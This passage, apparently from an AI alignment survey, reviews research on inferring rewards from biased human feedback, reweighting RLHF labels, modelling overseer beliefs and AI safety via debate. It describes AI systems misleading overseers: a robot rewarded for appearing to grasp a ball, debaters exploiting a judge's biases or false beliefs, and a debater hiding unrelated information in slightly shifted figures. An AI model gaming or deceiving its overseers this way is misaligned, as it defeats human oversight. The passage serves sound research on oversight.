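People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observing behaviour. Their theorem rules out learning without any such assumptions, so it matters how few are enough.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two sets of assumptions under which a person's biases might be learned from their behaviour. In the first, the designer knows the reward in some of the tasks, much as when calibrating β. In the second, the designer knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. Both also assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

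The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and gave the probability of each move. When the rewards for some tasks were known, the researchers trained the network to predict the person's moves in those tasks. They then froze it and adjusted the rewards in the other tasks until its predictions matched the person's moves. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

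The people were simulated too, and moved around 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal. Of the five biased ones, one was short-sighted, two had trouble with nearby temptations, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. Each of the six also had a noisy version. For each learned reward, Shah and colleagues measured the percentage of the maximum true reward that a system would earn by following it. The table averages these percentages.

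| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts near optimal and learns both | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning, assumes near-optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions, but much of the gain comes from detecting noise rather than bias. A designer who knew only whether the person was noisy could choose the better fixed assumption and get 87% and 85%. Learning from known rewards improved on this by 7 points for noisy people and by nothing for the others.

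Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is smaller than the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. This holds for people who made no random mistakes, for whom exact planning that ignored the biases beat every network. But when people did make random mistakes, exact planning did far worse than either learning method because it treated the mistakes as deliberate.

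In the most telling result, a version that skipped the initial training on optimal agents learned rewards that earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, it predicted an optimal person's moves with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version with that training. It predicted the person better despite learning almost nothing about what they wanted, as both theoretical arguments would suggest.

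The version with known rewards needed 7,000 demonstrations in tasks where the designer knew the reward, and collecting that many from real people would be expensive. Like a fitted β, the learned planner may be wrong for tasks harder than the ones used to fit it.

### Careful judgments and response times

A designer can also assume that people judge better in some conditions than in others. Suppose an overseer prefers the longer of two answers 60% of the time after one minute's thought and 20% after ten. The overseer might really value length when in a hurry, and behaviour alone can't rule that out. But if the designer assumes that slower judgments are closer to R*, the fall in the log odds, from 0.4 to −1.4, shows how much hurrying shifted the overseer's choices towards the longer answer.

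This is a mild normative assumption, because anyone who accepts the definition of R* already gives informed reflection priority over first reactions. However, the comparison reveals only errors that the extra time removes. If the overseer misses a security hole after one minute and still misses it after ten, the two judgments will agree.

The time people take when nobody sets a limit is also informative. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Let r be the difference in reward between A and B, and let a be the threshold, which is higher for a more cautious person. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas:

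log odds of A = 2a · r

average time = a · tanh(a · r) / r

The choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model with β equal to 2a. Choices alone determine only the product of a and the reward difference r, but decision times can separate the two. The person picks the better option 88% of the time whether a and r are both 1 or a is 2 and r is 0.5, but each decision takes four times as long in the second case. If the model is right, choices and times together determine both β and r without any task where the reward is known.

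Choices and response times can be enough to recover the average preference of labellers who want different things, even if each person makes only one choice. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assuming that the labellers share one unknown threshold. The usual datasets for training language models do not include response times, although recording them would cost very little.

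*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses weaker assumptions. The option a person picks most often can be worse on average, even when the noise in their preferences averages to zero. Suppose x seems better than y by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 2 on the rest. The person usually picks x, although y is better by 0.2 on average. Stronger feelings produce faster choices, so the person would choose y faster than x. If they instead choose y more slowly, and pick x more often, then x must be at least as good on average, whatever the distribution of the noise.

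Response times can replace assumptions about random error, but they don't help with systematic error. In models of response times, anything that consistently pulls a person towards an option counts as part of its value, so an overseer who quickly picks the wrong answer because it sounds confident would appear to have a strong preference for it. Long texts also take longer to read, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the delay before a person starts weighing the options may depend on the text.

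### Using what psychologists know

Human biases are partly known. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. But a learner that assumes the wrong bias may do worse than one that assumes none. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may infer that they enjoy writing late at night and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

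In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested how accurate a learner's model of a person's biases has to be. They simulated people with many different biases and gave the learner either the correct model of the bias or a wrong one. With the correct model, the learner often inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

One of their gridworlds shows why. A large reward lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward is closer. A rational person walks around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing, so a learner can't infer the small reward's value from their path. A myopic person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. A learner that knows about the myopia can therefore tell the two cases apart.

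They found the same in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the learner did little better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This made the rewards much easier to tell apart, although the short-sighted drivers still drove badly.

The result is different if the learner wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality with a β of 10. The myopic person described earlier heads for the reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is out of sight. If the top reward is better by 3, and we ignore discounting, a β of 10 implies that the person is about ten trillion times less likely to choose the bottom reward than the top one. The learner therefore treats the person's choice as near proof that the top reward cannot be that good.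 In the random environments Chan and colleagues tested, this kind of error could leave the learner with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the person, though the high β may account for some of the harm.

The results suggest that even partial knowledge of psychology helps. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it mistook one form of myopia for another, such as steep discounting for a fixed planning horizon. This is a good reason to model biases that psychologists have documented, even roughly. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the researchers told the learner what kind it was. Real overseers have several biases at once, and a designer has to decide which of them affect a given judgment.

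### Modelling what the overseer believes

Some bad feedback comes from a false belief about what the AI did. In one well-known case, people watching a simulated robot on video praised it for grasping a ball when its hand was only in front of the ball. If the learner knew that they believed the robot had grasped the ball, it could infer that they like grasping and stop rewarding the mere appearance of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory.

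One approach treats an outcome as a set of features, each present to some degree. The outcome's value is the sum of those degrees, each weighted by how much the overseer cares about that feature. The overseer's rating is the same weighted sum, but uses the degrees to which the overseer believes the features are present. The designer has to know the list of features, how strongly each is present in any outcome, and how strongly the overseer believes it is present. Only the weights are unknown, so each rating gives a linear equation in the weights.

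In a simplified version of one of their examples, a code reviewer gives 4 points for a program that works, 1 for simplicity and −10 for a security hole. The learner does not know these weights. The reviewer rates one working program 4 after missing a security hole in it, and rates a simple working program 5. The two ratings determine the weights for working and for simplicity. But neither rating depends on the weight for security holes, so even a reward that favours security holes would fit.

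If the reviewer notices a hole in a third program and rates it −6, the learner can work out that a hole lowers a program's value by 10 points and correct the value of the first program from 4 to −6. This correction is possible only because the learner has the information that the reviewer missed the hole in the first program. Without that information, the two programs would have the same features but very different ratings, and the learner might settle on an intermediate weight for holes.

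Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true values if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features that the overseer believes are present in various observations. In practice, the overseer must notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, though not in every instance. If overseers never notice a kind of flaw, their feedback can't reliably determine its weight. If the designer already knows something about the weights, such as that two of them are equal, the overseer doesn't have to notice as much.

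Nobody can write down every feature an overseer cares about, so Lang and Forré also ask when a different model can replace the true one. The substitute must be rich enough to reproduce any combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows, but restricted enough that the feedback determines the values. Adding features makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

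They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer sees the grid only from below, so can't tell how high anything is, and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A designer's model can treat mirror-image positions as different and still recover the reward, as long as it is constrained to give them equal rewards. Without that constraint, the model could raise the reward of one position and lower that of its mirror image by the same amount without changing the overseer's feedback.

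For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features. The designer would not have to interpret these representations, as long as the overseer's concepts are linear combinations of them. To represent the overseer's beliefs, they propose prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. Using an earlier version would work only if it missed the same things people miss, and AI systems and people don't necessarily find the same things difficult. The theory also corrects only for mistaken beliefs about the features. If a reviewer correctly sees that an answer is long and gives it extra credit for its length, the learner will infer that the reviewer values length.

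## Can biased judgments be corrected by reweighting them?

A designer who cannot model a bias in detail may still be able to tell which judgments it probably affected and give them less weight. The Boltzmann-rational model has a parameter for this, β. A learner draws weaker conclusions from a judgment with a low β, so varying β between judgments gives them different weights. Ghosal and colleagues fitted one β for each type of feedback, but each annotator, question or judgment can have its own.

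### A weighted vote

Suppose several people compare answers A and B, and judgment i has weight βᵢ. Let sᵢ be 1 if that judgment favours A and −1 if it favours B, and write Δ for the learned advantage of A over B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the Δ that minimises

L(Δ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−βᵢ · sᵢ · Δ)).

The slope of this loss at Δ = 0 is −½ · Σ βᵢsᵢ. The loss is convex, so it falls towards positive Δ exactly when that slope is negative, which means that the learner ranks A first if and only if

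Σ βᵢsᵢ > 0.

The learner adds up the weights behind each answer and prefers the answer with the larger total. If three people choose a worse answer because of a bias and one chooses the better answer, the learner prefers the better answer only if the sound judgment has more than three times the weight of each biased one. Changing a shared β never helps, because it multiplies both totals equally. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 only changes the learned difference from −1.1 to −11.

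This is exact if nothing else constrains the pair's scores. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on one question also affects its scores on others.

### Using an AI model to find biased judgments

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set the weight of each judgment with the formula

β = logistic(k · (θ − D)),

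where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). D is an AI model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it.

The main illustration is the Linda problem from psychology. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second description, although it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Under the formula, an annotator who makes this mistake should get a high D and a low β, while an annotator who avoids it on the same question keeps a high β.

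The table shows when the formula would reverse a vote of three biased judgments to one sound one.

| k | θ | D, biased choice | D, sound choice | Sound weight ÷ biased weight | Vote reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20.1 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.6 | No |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.1 | No |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 16.6 | Yes |

In the third row, the detector gives the biased choice three times the suspicion score of the sound one, but both scores are below the threshold, so both judgments keep nearly full weight.

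The last row uses the values that Horter and colleagues chose for their main experiment, which make the formula very sensitive to the detector's scores. The detector was used to pick the more biased of two answers, so its scores for the two should add up to one. A split of 0.52 to 0.48 is then enough to overturn a three-to-one vote, so when people disagree about a question, the detector's scores practically determine the outcome.

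### Results on questions designed to mislead

The main experiment used CogBias, a collection of about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to its least biased and most biased answers, and treated the least biased one as correct. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters, and tested that model on 2,900 new questions.

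Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after training with different mixtures of labels.

| Biased to sound labels | Fixed β of 1 | β set by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, labels that were wrong three quarters of the time produced a model that was wrong nearly all the time, because optimisation amplified the majority's error. Values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, and neither did a random β for each question, because all the labels on a question still shared the same β. The detector's weights reversed the result without a significant loss on a separate truthfulness test. A second language model also improved, from 45.8% before training to 60.0%.

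The gain varied sharply around this average, depending on the bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

A rough calculation explains the split. Suppose there are 100 questions about the same bias, each with three biased labels and one sound one, and the reward model can learn only a general tendency to favour or avoid the biased kind of answer. When the detector is right about a question, the sound label keeps its weight and the three biased ones lose almost all of theirs. When it is wrong, the biased labels keep their weight instead. If the detector is right on a share q of the questions, about 100q sound labels and 300(1 − q) biased ones keep their weight, so the sound labels outnumber the biased ones only if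 q is above 75%. With five biased labels to one, q has to be above 83%. This fits the finding that every bias with almost no improvement had a detector accuracy below 80%.

Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak detectors. They added noise to the detector's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and compared the average difference in weight when the detector was right with the average difference when it was wrong. The ratio stayed above 1, so they conclude that the method tolerates noise well. But the ratio doesn't account for how often the detector is wrong or how many biased labels there are for each sound one. They also did not retrain the models with the noisy scores.

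They also report that a poor detector did no more damage than fixed-β training, which reduced accuracy to almost nothing. So on the four biases that the detector could not recognise, the reweighted model was probably much worse than the model before any training.

### How realistic the test was

None of the labels came from people. Each pair contained one correct answer and one that showed a known bias, so a detector that could spot the bias could also spot the error. Ordinary preference data contain many pairs in which neither answer shows a bias, or both do. An annotator might choose a longer answer because it is more thorough, and a detector that mistakes this for a bias would discard a sound judgment. The experiment included no such pairs, so it did not test for this mistake.

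Two steps in the method also require somebody to know the right answers. For some biases, the detector scored the less biased answer as more biased, so Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. After this correction, the detector picked out the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. They also chose k and θ by testing how well different values separated correct from biased choices in a validation set.

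Twenty examples are not many for deciding whether to reverse a detector's scores. A detector that is right 60% of the time will get fewer than half of 20 examples right about one time in eight, and the designer would then reverse its scores by mistake.

A stronger detector may not need this correction. On a smaller set of 205 questions about eight biases, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the more biased answer 98% of the time without it. When the labels again favored the wrong answer three to one, the trained model reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by about eight points, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

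### Weighting questions instead of judgments

Horter and colleagues also used the smaller dataset to test a simpler idea, trusting every judgment less when the question is likely to mislead people. This did not improve accuracy, which was 9.4%, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β and 54.6% for weights based on the chosen answer. They suggest that weighting by question discards the valuable judgments of people who were not misled. More basically, the weighted-vote condition implies that a weight that depends only on the question cannot change which answer wins, because everyone who answered that question shares the same β.

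Reweighting can still change what a reward model learns from several questions together. Suppose the model learns a single trade-off between accuracy and length, and every comparison is between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. On 100 easy questions, annotators pick the accurate answer 90 times. On 200 hard ones, they cannot check the facts and pick it only 40 times. The long answers win by 170 to 130 overall. If the easy questions have a β of 1 and the hard ones a β of 0.1, the accurate answers win the weighted count by 94 to 26, and the reward model learns to favour accuracy on the hard questions as well.

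Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) take such an approach in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. They adjust the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match what the annotator really values. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustments depend on how difficult the judgment is, which can be predicted by a model or inferred from signals such as the time an annotator spends.

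The approach depends on judgments of easy questions generalizing correctly to hard ones. This is plausible for factual accuracy, because people usually prefer true claims when they can check them, but less plausible for flaws that annotators never notice.

### Annotators who are reliably wrong

All of these weights are positive, so they cannot overturn a unanimous vote for the worse answer. A negative β can, because it makes a choice of one answer count as evidence for the other. If three annotators, each with a β of −0.5, choose the worse answer and one with a β of 1 chooses the better answer, all four judgments count towards the better answer, with a total weight of 2.5.

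In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn such a number, which they call trust, for each annotator together with the reward. Trust should end up positive for reliable annotators, near zero for those who answer at random, and negative for those who consistently prefer the option with the lower reward.

As in the method of Shejole and colleagues, a learner cannot tell from the choices alone which annotators are reliable, so it could just as well trust the unreliable ones and pursue the opposite of the true reward. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything. The first update therefore gives every annotator equal weight, and the larger group determines its direction. As the method learns the reward, it increases its trust in annotators who agree with that reward and reverses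 the judgments of those who consistently disagree.

In simulations with four annotators, run 200 times for each mixture, the method found the right direction every time when three annotators were reliable and one consistently preferred worse options. It never did when those numbers were swapped. With ten annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered the consistently wrong ones. An annotator who reversed only a quarter or half of their answers ended up with a trust near zero or slightly above it, so the method gave their judgments little weight without reversing them.

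This is useful against an annotator who is malicious, or who has misread the instructions and marks the worse answer each time. It is poorly suited to ordinary biases. Suppose the worse answer is longer in a fifth of comparisons, and an annotator is right on only 20% of those but on 90% of the rest. The annotator is right 76% of the time and should get a positive β, but that β also gives weight to their mistakes about length. If most annotators share the bias, the majority rule makes things worse, because an annotator who resists the bias appears unreliable.

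Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make β a function of information about the annotator, such as age or education, and allow it to be zero or negative. To separate β from the reward, they assume that the designer knows one part of this function. This assumption serves the same purpose as Hosseini and colleagues' assumption of a reliable majority.

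Demographic information may not reveal much about how people judge, however. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied how 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset used a rating scale from 0 to 100. They differed in their baselines and in how widely they spread their scores. Of six personal characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was detectably related to these habits, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in baselines. The result suggests that a designer would have to learn about each annotator individually, although a rating habit is not the same thing as a β.

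Raj fitted a scale and a baseline for each person after training the reward model. The correction reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.6%. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3% because a positive rescaling cannot change the order of a person's scores. Individual weights can alter a ranking only if the designer applies them during training, when the model has to fit conflicting judgments from different people.

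### When the detector shares the bias

Some methods look for unreliable judgments without an outside detector. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct, trains the language model with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) addresses pairs on which annotators disagree, which standard methods treat the same as unanimous ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) gives each comparison its own probability that the recorded preference is the reverse of the intended one.

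These are sensible ways to find slips and careless work, because such errors stand out from the other data, but a shared bias does not. Suppose a learner's prior is that 90% of labels are correct, and a three-to-one vote has led it to estimate a 75% probability that the biased answer is better. By Bayes' rule, each biased label is then about 96% likely to be correct, and the sound label 75% likely. Weighting the labels by these probabilities increases the majority's lead from 3:1 to nearly 4:1.

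An AI detector could avoid this problem by using knowledge that the annotators did not, but it may share their biases. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, found that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. They examined 14 preference datasets and found that human labels favour longer answers too. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that language models pick up cognitive biases from people during training.

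A detector with the same bias as some of the annotators can even overturn a correct majority. Suppose three people choose the better answer and one chooses a worse answer that is longer, and a detector that favours length gives the better answer a D of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, the three sound judgments have a total weight of 0.14 and the biased one has 0.95, so the reward model learns the bias towards length.

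Horter and colleagues expect detectors to do better than this, because a model's training data include explanations of each bias, and recognising a bias from its description may be easier than avoiding it. Their results offer some support for this. The detector for CogBias was closely related to the language model they trained. That model answered only 42.4% of the questions correctly at first, but the detector identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. The correction with annotated examples accounts for an unknown part of that difference.

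Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a detector can correct biased judgments, because that depends on its accuracy on the questions that mislead most overseers. A detector could be right on 85% of all questions but only 40% of the misleading ones. To measure this, a designer needs questions that most overseers get wrong but whose answers are known. Psychologists have collected many such questions about probability and sunk costs. But the people who annotate examples may miss a subtle flaw in a long program or research plan, just as other overseers do, and a detector calibrated on their answers would learn to approve the mistake.

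### Overruling what people said

Reweighting also raises an ethical objection, because an AI model decides that an annotator's stated preference should hardly count. Horter and colleagues accept that this risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may help people who have to decide quickly, but a language model has no such need, and its users may accept its answers without much questioning.

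The reply is convincing for the Linda problem. Most people who understand the argument would presumably agree they had made a mistake, so their first answer is a poor guide to R*. But the reply supports a narrower method than the one in the formula. Psychologists have shown that people are prone to certain biases, while D is an AI model's guess that one of those biases explains a particular choice. An annotator may prefer a reassuring answer to a blunt one because they want reassurance. Nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether that preference is a value or an error, so whoever builds the detector has to decide.

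A designer could reduce the risk by returning heavily discounted judgments to the annotators and explaining the suspected error. If they changed their minds, their own standards would justify the discount. This would take more work than silent reweighting, and the explanations could themselves mislead people, but the annotators would be able to overrule the detector.

### Training people to fit the model

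A designer can try to change how people make judgments instead of adjusting the judgments afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to judge the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. They tried to change how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves.

Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the destination earned 50. Suppose one clip shows three moves that collect a coin but take the vehicle three steps further from its destination, and another shows three moves straight towards it. The first clip earns −2 points and the second −3, so someone who adds up the rewards within each clip prefers the first. But the detour loses five points by the end of the journey, so someone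 who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second. Most algorithms assume that people add up the rewards, which is called the partial-return model. The regret model instead assumes that people compare each decision with the best one available. An algorithm based on the wrong model will draw wrong conclusions from people's choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people:

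- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's total reward or its regret. With about 40 people in each group, this moved choices significantly towards whichever model the numbers came from. It isn't usable in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward.
- **Training.** Ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. Their choices then fitted the corresponding model significantly better than those of an untrained group.
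- **Rewording the question.** Nine people in each group saw a different question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return, by a small but significant amount. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, probably in part because people already tended to judge by regret.

Better agreement with the assumed model did not always produce a better learned reward. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices were worse than those learned from the untrained group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what partial-return comparisons can identify. An overseer's choices can therefore fit the assumed model and still not provide the information needed to learn the reward.

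They also trained people on the vehicle task and then asked them to judge a spaceship game with different rewards. Partial-return training carried over to the new game, but regret training did not significantly change people's choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and participants in that group reported more difficulty concentrating. In a version of the vehicle task with random teleports, rewording the question significantly moved people towards a model other than the intended one.

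These studies are small and use simple games, but their approach has an advantage over reweighting because the annotators still make the final choice. A developer could teach annotators about the Linda problem, or ask them which answer is more accurate before asking which they prefer. However, the participants in these experiments already knew what everything in the game was worth and could see everything that happened. Training can teach overseers which question to answer, but a reviewer who has learned to judge programs only on safety will still approve a security hole they cannot recognise.

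## What does debate require of its judge, and can it tolerate errors?

Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because the judge decides what counts as a refutation. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

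With strong debaters, the judge may have very little to do. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims, correctly, that there are 168 primes below 1,000. She also gives the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 168. If her total were wrong, at least one of those counts would be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, would pick that half. Alice would then divide it again, and after about ten rounds they would disagree about a single number, which the judge could test. Checking a count of all primes with up to 100 digits would take about 330 rounds. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters and a judge who can do only short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

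In the same example, a single mistake by the judge can make the debate produce the wrong total, even if the judge is right about every other number below 1,000. Many people would take 91 for a prime, although it is 7 × 13. If the judge does, Alice can claim 169 primes and add one to every count whose range includes 91. Her sums all work, and the judge agrees with her about 91, the only number she gets wrong. An honest Alice who says 168 would lose, because Bob could keep choosing the half that contains 91.

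### When the false answer is easier to believe

Human judges are less predictable than this, so it helps to have a model with some randomness. Suppose the honest side wins with probability

σ(βm + b),

where σ is the logistic function, m is the honest side's real advantage, meaning how much better its case is, and β is the judge's rationality parameter. The number b is the honest side's net rhetorical advantage, which is negative when the false answer is easier to make convincing. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra pull, like the pull of length in the earlier example.

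| βm | b | Honest side wins one judgment | Honest side wins a majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 38% | 1% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 62% | 99% |

Repeating independent judgments helps only when βm is larger than −b. If b is zero, enough judgments will give the correct verdict at any positive β, but a weak judge with βm at 0.05 needs about 4,300 of them to be right 95% of the time. If b is −1 and βm is 0.5, more judgments make the verdict less likely to be correct.

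In these terms, the premise is that βm + b stays above zero when both debaters argue as well as they can. Debaters could keep it there by bringing out evidence, which raises βm, or by warning the judge about a bias, which brings b closer to zero. But they could also learn which falsehoods the judge likes to hear. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who adjusts when somebody reveals a bias may reach unbiased verdicts, while one who welcomes statements that fit the bias may end up with even more biased debates. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability, though the paper presents this only as an intuition.

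Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their possible remedies include majority votes, more weight for better judges, clearer instructions, practice, and avoiding questions that people cannot judge confidently. A majority vote helps if judges have different biases and most are right about the question, but not if they share the bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence that debate helps human judges correct their prior beliefs.

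When b is too negative, the true answer may disappear from the debate. In the original proposal, the debaters choose which answers to defend and may both defend the same one. With βm at 0.5 and b at −1, a debater who defends the true answer against a false one wins 38% of the time, and if both defend the same answer, each wins half the time. The false answer is therefore the better choice whatever the opponent does, and training will push both debaters towards it. Each would then win half of its debates, as two well-matched honest debaters would, so the problem would not show in the win rates.

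A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that debate can help a weak judge but can also mislead it. Two game-playing programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The honest program argued for the correct digit, and the liar argued for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest program won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar was counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits could succeed. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit, the honest program won on only 74.4%.

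The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Debate removed most of the judge's errors, but an opponent could exploit most of those that remained.

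### Can equally skilled debaters cancel the bias?

One might reply that b should be close to zero because both debaters can exploit the same bias. For example, if the judge is impressed by confidence, both will sound confident. Irving and colleagues propose to train the debaters by self-play, with the same model on both sides, so neither should be more eloquent.

Designers can correct for a judge's bias towards a style or a speaking position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that when language models debate in turn, the second speaker has a significant advantage. Holding each debate twice with the order reversed would cancel it. Irving and colleagues also suggest a handicap, like the extra points that the second player receives in Go. Designers can calculate this handicap from how often the second speaker wins, but they cannot calculate one for false answers without knowing which answers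 are false.

Equal skill also doesn't help if the judge's bias favours a particular answer. If a judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime, either debater can exploit that belief only by arguing that 91 is prime.

A commenter on *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, a post that proposes debates between AI-assisted humans, gave another reason for doubt. Suppose you advise a rock-paper-scissors player who dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock instead a third of the time. To get them to play each move equally often, you should recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. This advice fully compensates for the bias, but it differs from what you would give an unbiased player. The post's author agreed that a human in the middle could change the best strategy, but was not very worried, because the aim was for the process to end up as amplification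 rather than debate.

The human in that proposal helps produce the arguments rather than judging them, but the objection applies to judges too. Two debaters might cancel each other's rhetorical advantage without telling the judge what is most relevant. For example, if the judge distrusts statistics and likes anecdotes, both sides will tell anecdotes. This might bring b to zero, but it could also reduce βm, because anecdotes reveal less about which side is right.

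### The human oracle

Proofs about debate usually avoid these difficulties by treating the human as an oracle whose answers count as correct. They show how to use a few of those answers to check a computation that would otherwise need a great many.

The first such result required the honest side to be able to simulate an exponential number of steps, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. For a class of problems, they designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their protocols also allow the oracle's answers to vary at random.

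*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one of these protocols. Alice goes through the computation and states the probability of each result, such as a 70% chance that a person would answer yes to a question. Bob can challenge any of these figures. The judge then has the human answer the disputed question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure. The formula for the number of repetitions gives tens of millions even when the final result is only moderately sensitive to each step, but its constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer.

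This deals with random error, provided each answer is independent of the others, including earlier answers to the same question. But if people answer a question wrongly 60% of the time, the protocol will measure that rate precisely without correcting the error.

Holland and colleagues also show that a correct verdict does not limit what else the judge takes from a debate. Because the judge tolerates small discrepancies, Alice can encode information about an unrelated matter by shifting her figures slightly up or down, and still win. Each shift carries little information, but the total can grow with the number of rounds. They measure the information in the transcript, whether or not a person would notice it. More generally, they worry that a debater with many winning arguments can choose the ones that also influence the judge in some other way.

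### Flaws that neither debater can find

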